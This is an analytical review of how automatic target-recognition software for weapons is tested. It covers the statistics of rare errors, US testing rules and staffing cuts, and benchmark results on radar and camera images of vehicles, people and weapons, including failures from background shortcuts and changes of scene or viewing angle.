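Tests that vary one condition at a time miss the effects of combinations, which can be measured only by testing the conditions together. Suppose fog alone lowers accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent and camouflage netting alone lowers it to 85. Adding the two losses gives an expected accuracy of 80 per cent for a netted truck in fog. The real figure could be 45, because netting hides the outline and fog hides the small details the software could otherwise have used.

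The number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of factors. With eight factors (type of vehicle, viewing angle, distance, light, weather, background, occlusion and movement) and four settings for each, there are 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations. Testing each one thirty times would take almost two million trials, and every field trial needs vehicles, crews and time on a range.

Testers therefore have to choose which combinations of conditions to try. A few dozen well-planned trials can include every pair of settings at least once, such as dusk with long range. This works well for finding a pair that always makes the software fail, but it is poorly suited to finding one that does so one time in five, and it may miss a failure that takes three conditions at once. Testers can also draw conditions at random in the proportions expected in use, which gives a fair average but few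 examples of rare conditions.

Computer-generated images make it easy to test many combinations of conditions. But artificial images differ from real ones, which is itself a distribution shift, so testers have to check a sample of the results in the field.

Testing on altered photographs is an inexpensive middle option. Alblas and colleagues took a classifier of dog breeds and applied one of five disturbances to each test image: motion blur, artificial snow, artificial rain or one of two kinds of blacked-out area. Accuracy fell from 90 to 38 per cent, but that single figure does not show which disturbance reduced accuracy most. Each disturbance had four strengths, making 20 versions, so the 887 images provide only about 44 per version. None of the images combined two disturbances.

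### How many trials a claim requires

Rare errors take a great many trials to rule out. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, testers need that chance to be no more than 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3 ÷ p

To claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need 2,995 trials without an error. If one error occurs, they need about 4,740 trials in all.

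On the market street, the false-alarm rate had to be about 1 in 1,000 for nine alerts in ten to be right. Confirming that rate would take a test on 2,995 harmless passers-by with no false alarms. Even a system with a true rate ten times lower, 1 in 10,000, would have a 26 per cent chance of failing this test.

Trials must also be independent, so 3,000 frames of the same ten people do not count as 3,000 trials. A standard correction divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of images per clip and r is how similar the results within a clip are, from 0 to 1. With 30 images per clip and an r of 0.5, 3,000 images count as about 194 independent ones. A perfect score then supports only a claim that the error rate is below about 1.5 per cent.

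The claim also covers only the mix of conditions in the sample. Three thousand error-free trials in dry weather provide almost no evidence about performance in fog. Proving the same rate separately for each of the 65,536 combinations would take about 196 million trials, so testers always have to assume that some conditions are similar enough for results from one to apply to another.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* draws on work by Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research to describe how untested conditions can affect soldiers. Soldiers know to watch for a camera confusing trees with people if testing has revealed that mistake. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of warm radiators for people and no test included radiators, they have no reason to doubt the alert until after the shooting.

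### Searching for groups of related errors

Breaking results down by condition only helps with conditions that somebody has listed. Otherwise, analysts look through the wrong answers by hand for a pattern, which is slow. Alblas and colleagues propose to automate part of this search with vision-language models, which are trained on both images and text. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the test images and record which answers are right and which are wrong.
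2. Use a vision-language model to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar numbers.
3. Work out the average list for each class and subtract it from every image in that class. This should remove most of what the images owe to the object itself and leave mainly the surroundings.
4. Group the images whose remaining numbers are close together.
5. Give a second model, GPT-5 mini, a collage of ten images from each group and have it list five things they have in common.

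Analysts can then compare the classifier's accuracy across the groups, with a short description of each.

On the dog photographs, the method found nine groups that mostly made sense, such as puppies, dogs in snow and dogs on furniture. The classifier's accuracy was 90 per cent overall but 71 per cent in a group described as having cluttered backgrounds, blur and varied lighting. The lower score may reflect a real weakness, or it may be chance, because the group had only 14 images, of which the classifier got ten right. If its true accuracy on such images were 90 per cent, it would get ten or fewer right about 4 per cent of the time, and one such score among nine groups is not very surprising. The method left 53 per cent of the images in no group.

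It did better when the researchers added the five disturbances. Every image went into one of three groups, largely according to the type of disturbance, regardless of its strength. Snow and rain shared a group, as did blur and one kind of blackout. One description included the word "indoor", which did not consistently fit the images.

Military images were harder. For the Ukrainian pictures, the groups mostly matched the three source videos, which were already identifiable from the file names. One group consisted almost entirely of poor-quality footage, but its description did not mention this. When the team combined 2,197 military images from three collections, most of the 22 groups contained images from just one collection.

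The researchers suggest two reasons. Vision-language models were trained on fewer images of military vehicles than of dogs, and military vehicles appear against more monotonous backgrounds, so subtracting the average for "tank" may also remove some of the scenery. They conclude that the results do not yet justify fully automated validation. For now, the method can help testers choose what to test next. A controlled trial is still needed to establish whether clutter, blur or lighting caused the errors, and grouping test images cannot reveal failures in conditions missing from the test set.

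### What official testers require

The main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for enough testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, three senior officials must verify that it was tested under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. The standard of testing should reflect how much harm an unintended attack could do.

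The directive also requires each military service to monitor for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests. If the intended surroundings or targets differ substantially from those already approved, the weapon needs a new senior review. Arming the camera system and moving it from the strip to the market would presumably require one.

The directive doesn't specify a maximum error rate or a number of trials, and it doesn't define "realistic". It leaves a senior official to set minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Some defensive weapons that fire at objects under an operator's supervision need no senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. Neither exception removes the general duty to test.

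Scharre (2023), a defence analyst, noted that "sufficient confidence" had replaced "ensure" in an earlier version and called it a softer requirement. The new wording is statistically more accurate, since no finite number of trials can ensure anything. But confidence means little without a stated error rate and stated conditions.

A 2023 National Academies report recommended that the US Air Force appoint a senior officer or civilian to champion the testing of its AI. In December 2024 the Department of Defense issued a manual, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, with procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary that weakening safeguards in the update would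 risk friendly fire and harm to civilians.

The directive relies on the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, to judge whether the weapons it oversees have met the standard for realistic testing. That office is now much smaller. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery.

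The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects a year later. Its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. Staff told the auditors that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that the losses raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. These staff worked in an office that had just been cut, and they described a risk rather than a known defect in a particular weapon. But an overworked tester is less likely to notice when a weapon performs well on average but fails in clutter.

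A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), which opposes the cuts, cites further figures from the audit. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The oversight list had previously held 265 programmes, but in February 2026 it included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on a faster acquisition route. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing whether or not a programme is on the list, but this office does not check that unlisted programmes have been tested. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's separate office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

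By the end of July 2026, the test office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the letter. The reports described problems found in testing major weapons, and were one of the few public sources on how those weapons performed outside their makers' own trials.

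## Experiments with radar images of vehicles

Few official test reports are now public, so much of the open evidence on target recognition comes from benchmarks, shared sets of labelled images on which anyone can score a program. The most widely used benchmark for military vehicles consists of images from synthetic aperture radar. An aircraft sends out radio pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes from many points along its path into a picture as sharp as one from an antenna too long for any aircraft to carry. The radar works at night and through cloud. Bright spots in the picture mark surfaces that send the pulses straight back, and they change as the vehicle turns. A dark "shadow" lies where the vehicle blocked the beam. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues note in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* that an untrained person cannot tell different vehicles apart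 in such images.

### The MSTAR benchmark

The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) radar images in the 1990s. The usual test covers ten types of military vehicle: two tanks, four lighter armoured vehicles, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of all studies of radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR.

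In the standard operating condition, a network learns from 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees, which is how far below the horizontal the radar points, and is tested on naming the vehicle in 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Good networks get about 99 per cent right, but the training and test images differ little apart from the angle. Extended operating conditions change something more substantial. Li and colleagues compared A-ConvNet, a well-known network from 2016, with their own HDANet, which learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings.

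| What differs between training and test | Vehicle types | A-ConvNet | HDANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression angle, 17° to 15° (standard) | 10 | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Depression angle, 17° to 30° | 4 | 89.5% | 96.3% |
| Equipment fitted to the vehicle | 4 | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| Blacked-out squares on or near the vehicle | 10 | 74.8% | 86.5% |
| One grassland to two others | 3 | 69.1% | 94.8% |

Only the last row involves a change of place, and a small one, from one area of grass to another. A-ConvNet still misclassified almost a third of the images, with only three vehicle types to choose from.

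### Hiding the vehicle

A new field can matter this much if the network has learned to use the ground as a shortcut. Shaya measured how much the ground reveals about the vehicle by training a modern network, ConvNeXt, on altered images and testing it on images altered in the same way. In the background-only images, a black square covers the vehicle, while in the target-only images, everything outside that square is black.

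For MSTAR, the black square was 96 pixels wide in an image of 128 by 128, which left a frame of bare ground 16 pixels wide. From that frame alone, the network correctly identified the hidden vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A square 64 pixels wide gave almost the same score, so the identifying information is spread across the ground rather than concentrated around the vehicle's edges.

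The vehicle alone gave 98.5 per cent accuracy, and the whole image gave 99.1. The background clue most likely arose because each vehicle stood on its own patch of ground, which the radar imaged at both angles. Shaya could not confirm this because the details of the data collection are not public.

### Warnings since 2004

Researchers had known about the problem for two decades. In Shaya's account of the literature, Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods did well on MSTAR by using clutter that the training and test images shared. They warned against assuming that the methods would score as well in real conditions. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing found that a network with 97.6 per cent accuracy relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles, and another team trained a network on clutter alone and got more than 40 per cent accuracy. Geng and colleagues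 later reported that accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 per cent when they swapped the clutter in the test images.

Belloni and colleagues tested a network trained on whole images by blackening parts of the test images. Hiding the clutter cut accuracy from 98 to 33 per cent, almost as much as hiding the vehicle, which cut it to 27. These drops probably exaggerate the network's reliance on clutter, because its training included no blackened images and the blackening itself may have caused some of the errors. Shaya avoided this problem by blackening the training images too.

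*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) tracked networks during training and found that A-ConvNet first learned differences in the background. By contrast, *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) examined a network trained on MSTAR and concluded that it classified images by the target. Both findings can be true, since either cue is enough for a fairly high score and different networks may rely on different cues.

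### A larger benchmark with real scenery

MSTAR lasted so long partly because replacing it takes so much work. Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, needed nearly two years to produce a replacement, the benchmark ATRNet-STAR. It covers 40 types of civilian car, bus, truck and special vehicle. A drone imaged them with radar in a city, a factory, woodland, a sandstone area and a field of bare soil, at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The published total of 194,324 includes each image in two coordinate systems, so there are about 97,000 distinct images.

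The scenes are more realistic than MSTAR's grass but easier than a battlefield. The vehicles were parked with space between them, and the team left out crowded places such as car parks. Most flights took place on dry nights with little wind. Some of the hardest cases are missing because the labellers could not mark some heavily hidden vehicles. Every image in the classification test shows one vehicle of a known type, so the test cannot measure false alarms on empty ground.

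Liu and colleagues tried ten recognition methods and changed one condition at a time. The table gives the best score for each change.

| What differs between training and test | Best of ten methods |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random split) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radio waves) | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, 15° to steeper angles | 43.1% |
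| Simple scenes to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 29.0% |

The amount of training data varied between these tests, so small differences mean little, but the large ones are clear enough. Changes to the radar signal reduced accuracy modestly, while a new place or point of view reduced it by more than half.

Shaya then hid the vehicles in these images too. On the random split, the network scored 90.8 per cent with the whole image, 87.3 per cent with the vehicle alone and 63.3 per cent with the background alone. Guessing would score 2.5 per cent. Because the vehicles are not centred in these images, Shaya also trained a network only on the position of the black square. It scored 5.2 per cent, so position alone helps very little.

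Some of the 63.3 per cent background score may come from recognising particular patches of ground. The radar recorded each view in four polarisations, producing four images of the same vehicle on the same ground. If images were assigned individually at random to Shaya's training and test sets, about two-thirds of the test images had at least one other image of the same view in the training set.

### From open ground to city, factory and woodland

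In the official scene-change test, networks train on images from the sandstone and bare-soil scenes and must then identify the vehicles in images from the other three scenes.

| What the network sees | Familiar scenes | New scenes | Absolute drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% | 74.0 points |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% | 68.7 points |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% | 63.9 points |

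A network that saw the new backgrounds did 8 points worse than one that did not, and it did worse in all three new scenes. The backgrounds misled the network, since merely useless ones should have made little difference. City ground may resemble the sandstone on which one type of truck stood, biasing the network towards that truck. Or the network may have learned less about the vehicles because the ground was an easier cue. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

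Removing the background recovers only 8 of the 74 lost points. Accuracy on the "vehicle only" images still falls by 64 points, so most of the loss has another cause. The remaining clutter may be one. The visible square was 80 pixels wide, while the box around a typical vehicle measured 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of each image was still ground. Real scenery also alters the image of the vehicle itself. Liu and colleagues show examples in which buildings and roadside trees cast radar shadows across vehicles and echoes from nearby treetops overlap them.

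The training images were also unbalanced, with all 40 vehicle types on sandstone but only 11 on bare soil. The network was trained on the other 29 on sandstone alone, so it had little chance to learn to recognize the same vehicle on different ground. More varied training scenes might reduce the drop in scores on unfamiliar scenes, but this benchmark can't show by how much. The scores on familiar scenes are probably a little too high, because the test images were chosen at random and have near-duplicates in the training set.

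The spacing of viewing directions is a less convincing explanation for the low accuracy in the city. The drone imaged the sandstone vehicles from directions 30 degrees apart and the city vehicles from directions 5 degrees apart, so many city images show a vehicle from a direction missing in training. But accuracy was hardly better on the factory images (23.9 per cent) than on the city images (22.2 per cent), even though the factory images have the same 30-degree spacing as the sandstone ones.

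Programs that must both find and identify the vehicle also do worse in new scenes. DiffDet4SAR, the detector that did best in the new scenes, scored 37.2 there on a 100-point measure that combines both tasks, down from 90.9 on the random split.

### A model trained on radar images

Shaya adapted a second network, SARATR-X, to both benchmarks. ConvNeXt first learned from ordinary photographs, whereas SARATR-X is a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt to their own tasks) that learned from about 180,000 radar images. In the standard tests it matched ConvNeXt on whole images but was more accurate when the vehicle was hidden, scoring 79.2 per cent against 73.3 on MSTAR and 67.5 against 63.3 on ATRNet-STAR. In the new scenes it scored 16.8 per cent with the whole image and 26.1 per cent with the vehicle alone.

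SARATR-X learned by filling in hidden parts of radar images. Shaya suggests that this may have taught it the texture of terrain particularly well, but did not test the idea. It is also unclear whether SARATR-X is worse than ConvNeXt in new places. SARATR-X did better in the official benchmark, scoring 19.5 per cent to ConvNeXt's 16.5, so the ranking seems to depend on how each team trained the networks. Neither team got SARATR-X above 20 per cent on whole images.

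### The cost of a new viewing angle

Shaya also trained networks on images taken at some depression angles and tested them on images taken at others. Each network was trained on 230 images per vehicle type, whether they came from one angle or three, so that networks trained on more angles did not also have more data.

| Gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle | Average accuracy |
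|---|---|
| 15° | 57% |
| 30° | 39% |
| 45° | 26% |

Networks trained on images from a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent when tested at that angle. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0 per cent at 45 degrees, while one whose images were split between 15 and 30 degrees scored 63.9 per cent, because it had fewer images from 30 degrees, the angle that mattered most.

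More images from the wrong angle may not help much either. Liu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt network on nearly three times as many images, all taken at 15 degrees. It scored 63.2 per cent at 30 degrees, compared with 54.6 for Shaya's. At 60 degrees, however, it scored 21.3 per cent, about the same as Shaya's 22.4. The training methods differed, so the comparison is rough.

An aircraft can't always choose its viewing angle, because hills or air defences may force it to fly higher or keep further off. A drone flying at 300 metres looks down at 45 degrees on a truck 300 metres away across the ground, and at 15 degrees on one about 1,100 metres away. An experimental US Air Force targeting program also failed when the viewing angle changed. Shaya proposes a simple safeguard that uses the aircraft's known angle. The system would compare it with the nearest angle on file for each candidate vehicle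 and pass the image to a human analyst if the gap is large.

### Gaps in the reference library

Armed forces rarely have images of every vehicle from every angle. In the hardest test of how a network handles such gaps, Shaya trained it on images of all 40 types at 15 degrees but only 30 of them at 60 degrees, then tested whether it could identify the other ten at 60 degrees.

The network correctly identified 9.0 per cent of the images of the ten vehicle types missing from its training images at 60 degrees. A network trained without any images at 60 degrees got 22.4 per cent right, so training on the other 30 types at that angle made the missing ten harder to recognise. The first network labelled 89.5 per cent of the images of missing types as one of the 30, more than the 75 per cent that random errors would produce. Apparently it had learned that a picture taken from steeply above must show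 one of the vehicles in its training images from that angle. The effect was smaller at a gap of 30 degrees, where accuracy on the missing types fell from 41.0 to 28.7 per cent, and slight at 15 degrees.

An army is likely to have the fewest images of the vehicles it meets least often, such as a new enemy launcher or a local make of lorry. Software trained with too few images of the launcher would usually mislabel it as a familiar vehicle. Its operators would have little reason to suspect the error, because the same network correctly identified the 30 well-documented types 68.6 per cent of the time at that angle. Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident, but the published results count only the labels and don't show how confident the network was. A rule that rejects low-confidence answers might catch some of the errors.

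### Remedies and how hard their tests were

Some methods vary the background during training so that it no longer predicts which vehicle is shown. Others cut the background out of the image before it reaches the network, or train the network to suppress it internally. *IRASNet* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared all three approaches, training networks only on computer-generated radar images of ten military vehicles and then testing them on real radar images of the same vehicles.

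Two ordinary networks scored 91 and 94 per cent on whole images, but about 70 per cent when software first isolated the vehicle and its shadow from the background. The software depends on contrast, so when a real vehicle was only slightly brighter than the ground, it removed parts of the vehicle too. Shaya's target-only networks did not have this problem because people had already marked where each vehicle was, which software would have to do in the field.

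Jang and colleagues made the test harder for the other two approaches in two ways. They cut the vehicles out of the real images and pasted them onto other rural and urban backgrounds. Separately, they brightened the original background relative to the vehicle by 3 decibels, a factor of about 1.4.

| Method | Real images | New backgrounds pasted in | Brighter background |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN (no special treatment of clutter) | 91.5% | 86.5% | 64.5% |
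| CFA (varies the clutter in training) | 86.2% | 84.7% | 45.1% |
| HDANet (suppresses clutter) | 88.9% | 87.7% | 62.5% |
| IRASNet (suppresses clutter) | 96.0% | 93.4% | 70.4% |

CFA, the background-swapping method, lost only 1.5 points on new backgrounds, so its training made it fairly insensitive to what surrounds the vehicle. But it still lost 41 points when the background grew brighter.

IRASNet did best throughout. It is trained with outlines of each vehicle and its shadow, and learns to predict where they lie in a new image. It then suppresses the signal from everywhere else. Keeping the shadow helps because its shape reflects the vehicle's height and outline. Training also discourages features that differ between the original artificial images and altered copies, in the hope that the remaining features will also work on real images.

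The pasted backgrounds were a mild test, however. DANN, which has no means of suppressing clutter, lost only 5 points on them. Pasting changes the surroundings but leaves the vehicle's image as it was in an open field, with no wall blocking it and no overlapping echoes from branches. The depression angles also stayed between 14 and 17 degrees. IRASNet's 93.4 per cent is therefore good evidence that it can recognise a vehicle on unfamiliar ground, but weak evidence that it could do so among trees.

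HDANet's results show how large the difference between the two kinds of test can be. It lost about 1 point on pasted backgrounds and scored 94.8 per cent when it moved between MSTAR's grasslands. On ATRNet-STAR, it fell from 89.1 per cent on the random split to 33.6 per cent in the new scenes. Telling 40 types apart is harder than telling ten or three apart, but that doesn't explain the 55-point drop, because both ATRNet-STAR tests used the same 40 types.

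Even so, 33.6 per cent was the best result of the ten methods that Liu and colleagues tried in the new scenes. LDSF, a program that also uses the phase of the radar echo, came second with 29.7 per cent. Phase is the point in its cycle at which each wave returns. It helps to separate a vehicle from clutter, but it is very sensitive to direction. When the depression angle changed, LDSF scored 28.3 per cent and ConvNeXt 43.1, but ConvNeXt scored only 16.5 per cent in the new scenes and 4.2 per cent in the woodland.

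## Experiments with camera images of vehicles and people

Photographs are much cheaper to collect than radar images, and researchers can train a network on hundreds of millions of them before training it on images of tanks. But rain, snow, smoke and darkness affect cameras far more than radar, and people appear much smaller than vehicles in the images.

### Vehicles partly hidden from view

In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at TNO tested nine pretrained CLIP-family models on 18 types of military vehicle. A CLIP model compares a photograph with a short text for each type and picks the closest match, so it needs no training on the vehicles. The team collected about 50 public photographs per type and covered from 0 to 100 per cent of each test image with grey, in steps of 5 percentage points. They used five patterns: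 a block sliding in from the left, six vertical bars, randomly chosen squares of a grid, thin streaks like rain, and dots like snow.

Plotting accuracy against the share of the image covered gives a curve for each pattern. The robustness score is the area under this curve divided by the accuracy on uncovered images. A model whose accuracy did not fall as more of the image was covered would score 100 per cent.

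| Model | Accuracy, nothing covered | Snow | Rain | Grid | Bars | Sliding block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, older network design (ResNet) | 34.8% | 38.2% | 32.6% | 48.9% | 50.0% | 72.2% |
| Original CLIP, transformer (ViT-B/16) | 34.8% | 60.0% | 54.7% | 64.5% | 54.5% | 74.8% |
| PE-Core, medium (ViT-L) | 81.0% | 60.4% | 62.2% | 76.7% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| PE-Core, large (ViT-G) | 88.5% | 71.4% | 69.3% | 80.1% | 83.7% | 78.6% |

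Rain and snow reduced accuracy the most in eight of the nine models. The exception, in the second row, did slightly worse with bars than with rain. With about 80 per cent of the image covered, the medium PE-Core model was right about 59 per cent of the time with bars but only 21 per cent with rain. Bars leave whole pieces of the vehicle visible, such as a wheel or part of the turret, while streaks break up every piece. Heat maps of one model showed its attention spreading to the background when rain covered only 20 per cent of the image.

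The first two models in the table were equally accurate on clean images, but their snow scores differ by almost 22 points. The researchers attribute this gap to the models' designs. The older network starts by processing small neighbouring areas of the image, so dots disrupt its early steps. A transformer compares all parts of the image from the start and can give more weight to the clean ones.

Training on military vehicles had mixed effects. CLIPA, a model from a different branch of the family, got 55.6 per cent right without this training, 84.0 per cent after the team trained only its final layer, and 93.3 per cent after they trained the whole network. Its snow score fell from 54.0 per cent to 36.0 and 44.5 per cent respectively, partly because the score is divided by accuracy on clear images, which had risen. Multiplying the score by that accuracy gives an average accuracy over all amounts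 of snow of about 30 per cent without the training, 30 per cent with only the final layer trained and 42 per cent with the whole network trained. Full training therefore helped in snow too, but training only the final layer lowered accuracy in moderate snow, from 49.1 to 43.1 per cent when 30 per cent of the image was covered.

Grey dots imitate snow only crudely, because real snow also lowers contrast and whitens the ground. The team ran each test only once, on mostly sharp photographs with the vehicle in the middle.

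### Footage from Ukraine and from military sites

Alblas and colleagues ran the medium PE-Core model on the vehicle pictures from their three Ukrainian videos. It got 81 per cent right in the first video, 45 per cent in the second and 88 per cent in the third. The model had to name only broad types, such as "military truck", which should be easier than telling a T-72 from a T-90.

The second video's low quality is the most likely reason for the poor result. Snow on the ground seems to have mattered less, since the first video was snowy. But the videos presumably also differed in place, viewing angle and mix of vehicles, and 289 pictures from three videos are too few to separate these causes. In a group of 57 pictures, almost all from the second video, 25 answers were correct, so the 45 per cent is probably based on about 57 pictures.

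*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, which used unpublished footage from 80 videos so that no model could have trained on it. The test measured how well eight families of detector found people and vehicles at a military site in France and a test range in Norway, with snow, rain and trees in the way. The measure was average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is 100 per cent for a perfect detector. The best score was 29.3 per cent, even though the detectors did not have to distinguish a tank from a bus, since both counted as "vehicle".

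No model reached 10 per cent on aerial images of objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels under a stricter version of the measure that requires a tightly fitting box. Some errors, such as a box that left out a tank's barrel, would not matter in practice. Extra training on civilian drone footage of Chinese towns raised one detector's score on aerial footage from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent but lowered its score on ground footage from 26.9 to 18.9 per cent. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the test cannot show how much of the difference between the two views is due to location.

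Researchers can sometimes prepare a detector for a new condition if they know what it looks like. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) used image-generating software to add camouflage to photographs of plain vehicles, then trained a detector on the results. On real photographs of camouflaged vehicles, average precision rose by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. For multi-spectral covers, designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, it rose by just 4.4 points, and only when the generator had been tuned on real examples. The test photographs were mostly close-ups, so finding the vehicle was rarely the difficulty. An enemy trying to deceive the software could impair it more than any of these tests measured.

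### People seen from the air

In drone footage, a person may be only a few pixels tall. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) describes a dataset filmed over crowded beaches in which most people measure between 2 and 32 pixels. Much of the public evidence comes from search and rescue, where the software only has to find a person and doesn't have to determine who it is.

Benchmark scores for detecting people can be far too high. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) found that 66 of the 103 test images in one release of HERIDAL, a widely used set of photographs from mountain search exercises, were exact copies of training images. On a set of thermal images, their own small detector found 32.7 per cent of people with the published split between training and test images. It found 12.3 per cent when they kept whole blocks of recordings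 separate between training and testing, though they caution that the two tests also differed in other ways. YOLO11n, a standard detector, found 54.5 per cent with the recordings kept separate.

False alarms also rose in new places. Venkat and Anjali set YOLO11n's alert threshold to allow 0.5 false alarms per image at one location, but it produced 0.87 at the test locations. In an earlier run, a threshold meant to allow one false alarm per image let through about three. When a larger model on the ground checked the 16 most likely spots in each image, recall rose from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent. False alarms fell at some locations and rose at others, averaging 0.64 per image. At two images a second, that is about 77 a minute, although many would be repeated alarms for the same rock.

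The pair also flew a drone over a site that none of the models had seen. In 92 per cent of images, the best set-up placed a person walking in red on bright gravel, 117 metres below, among its 16 likeliest locations. For a person who kept still in earth-coloured clothes, the figure was at most 7.5 per cent from 60 metres upwards. When the same person wore a bright vest, it rose to as much as 100 per cent from 90 metres and 95 per cent from 60 metres. The test used a few clips from one site, and height, pose and cover varied together. But soldiers usually wear dull colours and frightened civilians may also lie still, so both could be similarly hard to detect.

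Venkat and Anjali report that Manzini and Murphy tried a detector on 18,759 video frames from a real wilderness search. The detector had found 84 per cent of people in HERIDAL, a standard image collection, but in the search it gave no useful lead, missed members of the search team and labelled bushes and rocks as people. Weather may be one reason for such gaps. *AegisBench* (2026) notes that HERIDAL and SARD, another standard collection, were filmed in calm, clear conditions. When its creators degraded the images to imitate bad conditions, detectors most often failed by missing the person entirely.

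*NOMAD* (Russell Bernal, Scheirer and Cleland-Huang, 2023) is a benchmark for detecting partly hidden people, graded by how much of them is visible from five distances. Evidence on crowds is weaker. *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (2026) reports robust detection in a crowded plaza, but the researchers judged this by looking at results on images from their own test set, which is little evidence of how well the system would work in crowds elsewhere.

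### Weapons, injuries and surrender

Weapon detectors get high scores in published tests, nearly always on images from the same collection as their training images. The detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) had a precision of 94.3 per cent and a recall of 90.2 per cent on 2,191 images kept out of training. But four-fifths of those images contained a weapon. If each of the weapon images contained exactly one, the detector made about 95 false detections, or roughly 4 per 100 images tested. On a street where one image in a thousand shows a weapon, the same rates would give about 43 false alarms for each weapon present, and a precision of about 2 per cent. The full system also requires a weapon to appear in several frames before it raises an alarm, which should reduce false alarms.

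Telling a weapon from a tool is harder to assess, because many image collections contain no tools that could be mistaken for weapons. Kambhatla, Islam and Ahmed (2025), in *ArmFormer*, trained a network to outline handguns, revolvers, rifles, knives and people. Their 8,097 images came from a general web collection and a database of firearms in films, and they removed distracting background before training. On test images from the same cleaned-up collection, the predicted and true outlines overlapped by 80.6 per cent on average. This test did not measure how often the network would mistake a farmer's hoe or a cameraman's tripod for a weapon.

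Body posture may help a detector tell whether someone is holding a gun, though the evidence here is a single example. In *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025), a detector mistook a student's book for a gun until the researchers added information about how the student was standing.

A soldier left defenceless by wounds is no longer a lawful target, so recognising injuries matters. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes drones and ground robots built to assess casualties in a DARPA contest. The team compared three methods of answering yes-or-no questions about close-up pictures. The best method for each question was right 83.5 per cent of the time about head injuries, 74.6 per cent about torso injuries and 50.5 per cent about severe bleeding. The casualties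 were manikins and actors in make-up, and the test pictures came from the team's own collection, so accuracy on real wounds could be quite different.

The same team found that a network that estimates heart rate from video had learned a shortcut. Its answers looked reasonable, but it tended to give 72 to 78 beats a minute whatever the true rate was, so a dying person could have appeared healthy.

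Research on recognising surrender has proposed methods but not measured their accuracy. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) lists basic signs of surrender among the things software might learn to recognise, but its demonstration uses a standard detector to find red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile hospital. General models can recognise the usual symbols of surrender. *MUCAR* (2025), a test of ambiguous phrases, includes a picture of someone holding up a white flag in a field. One model interpreted this as surrender, although the correct answer was that a person was lifting a piece of white cloth. Wrongly assuming surrender is the safer mistake for a weapon, but the model relied on a convention without evidence of what the person meant. Few soldiers carry a white flag, and raised hands can also be a wave or a call for help.

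### Why labels for combatants and civilians are scarce

A photograph of a tank contains nearly everything needed to label it, but labeling a photograph of a man with a rifle requires information from somebody who knows him. Armies that have such information have good reasons to keep it secret. Even the vehicle footage that Liezenga and colleagues used is available only to the project's partners.

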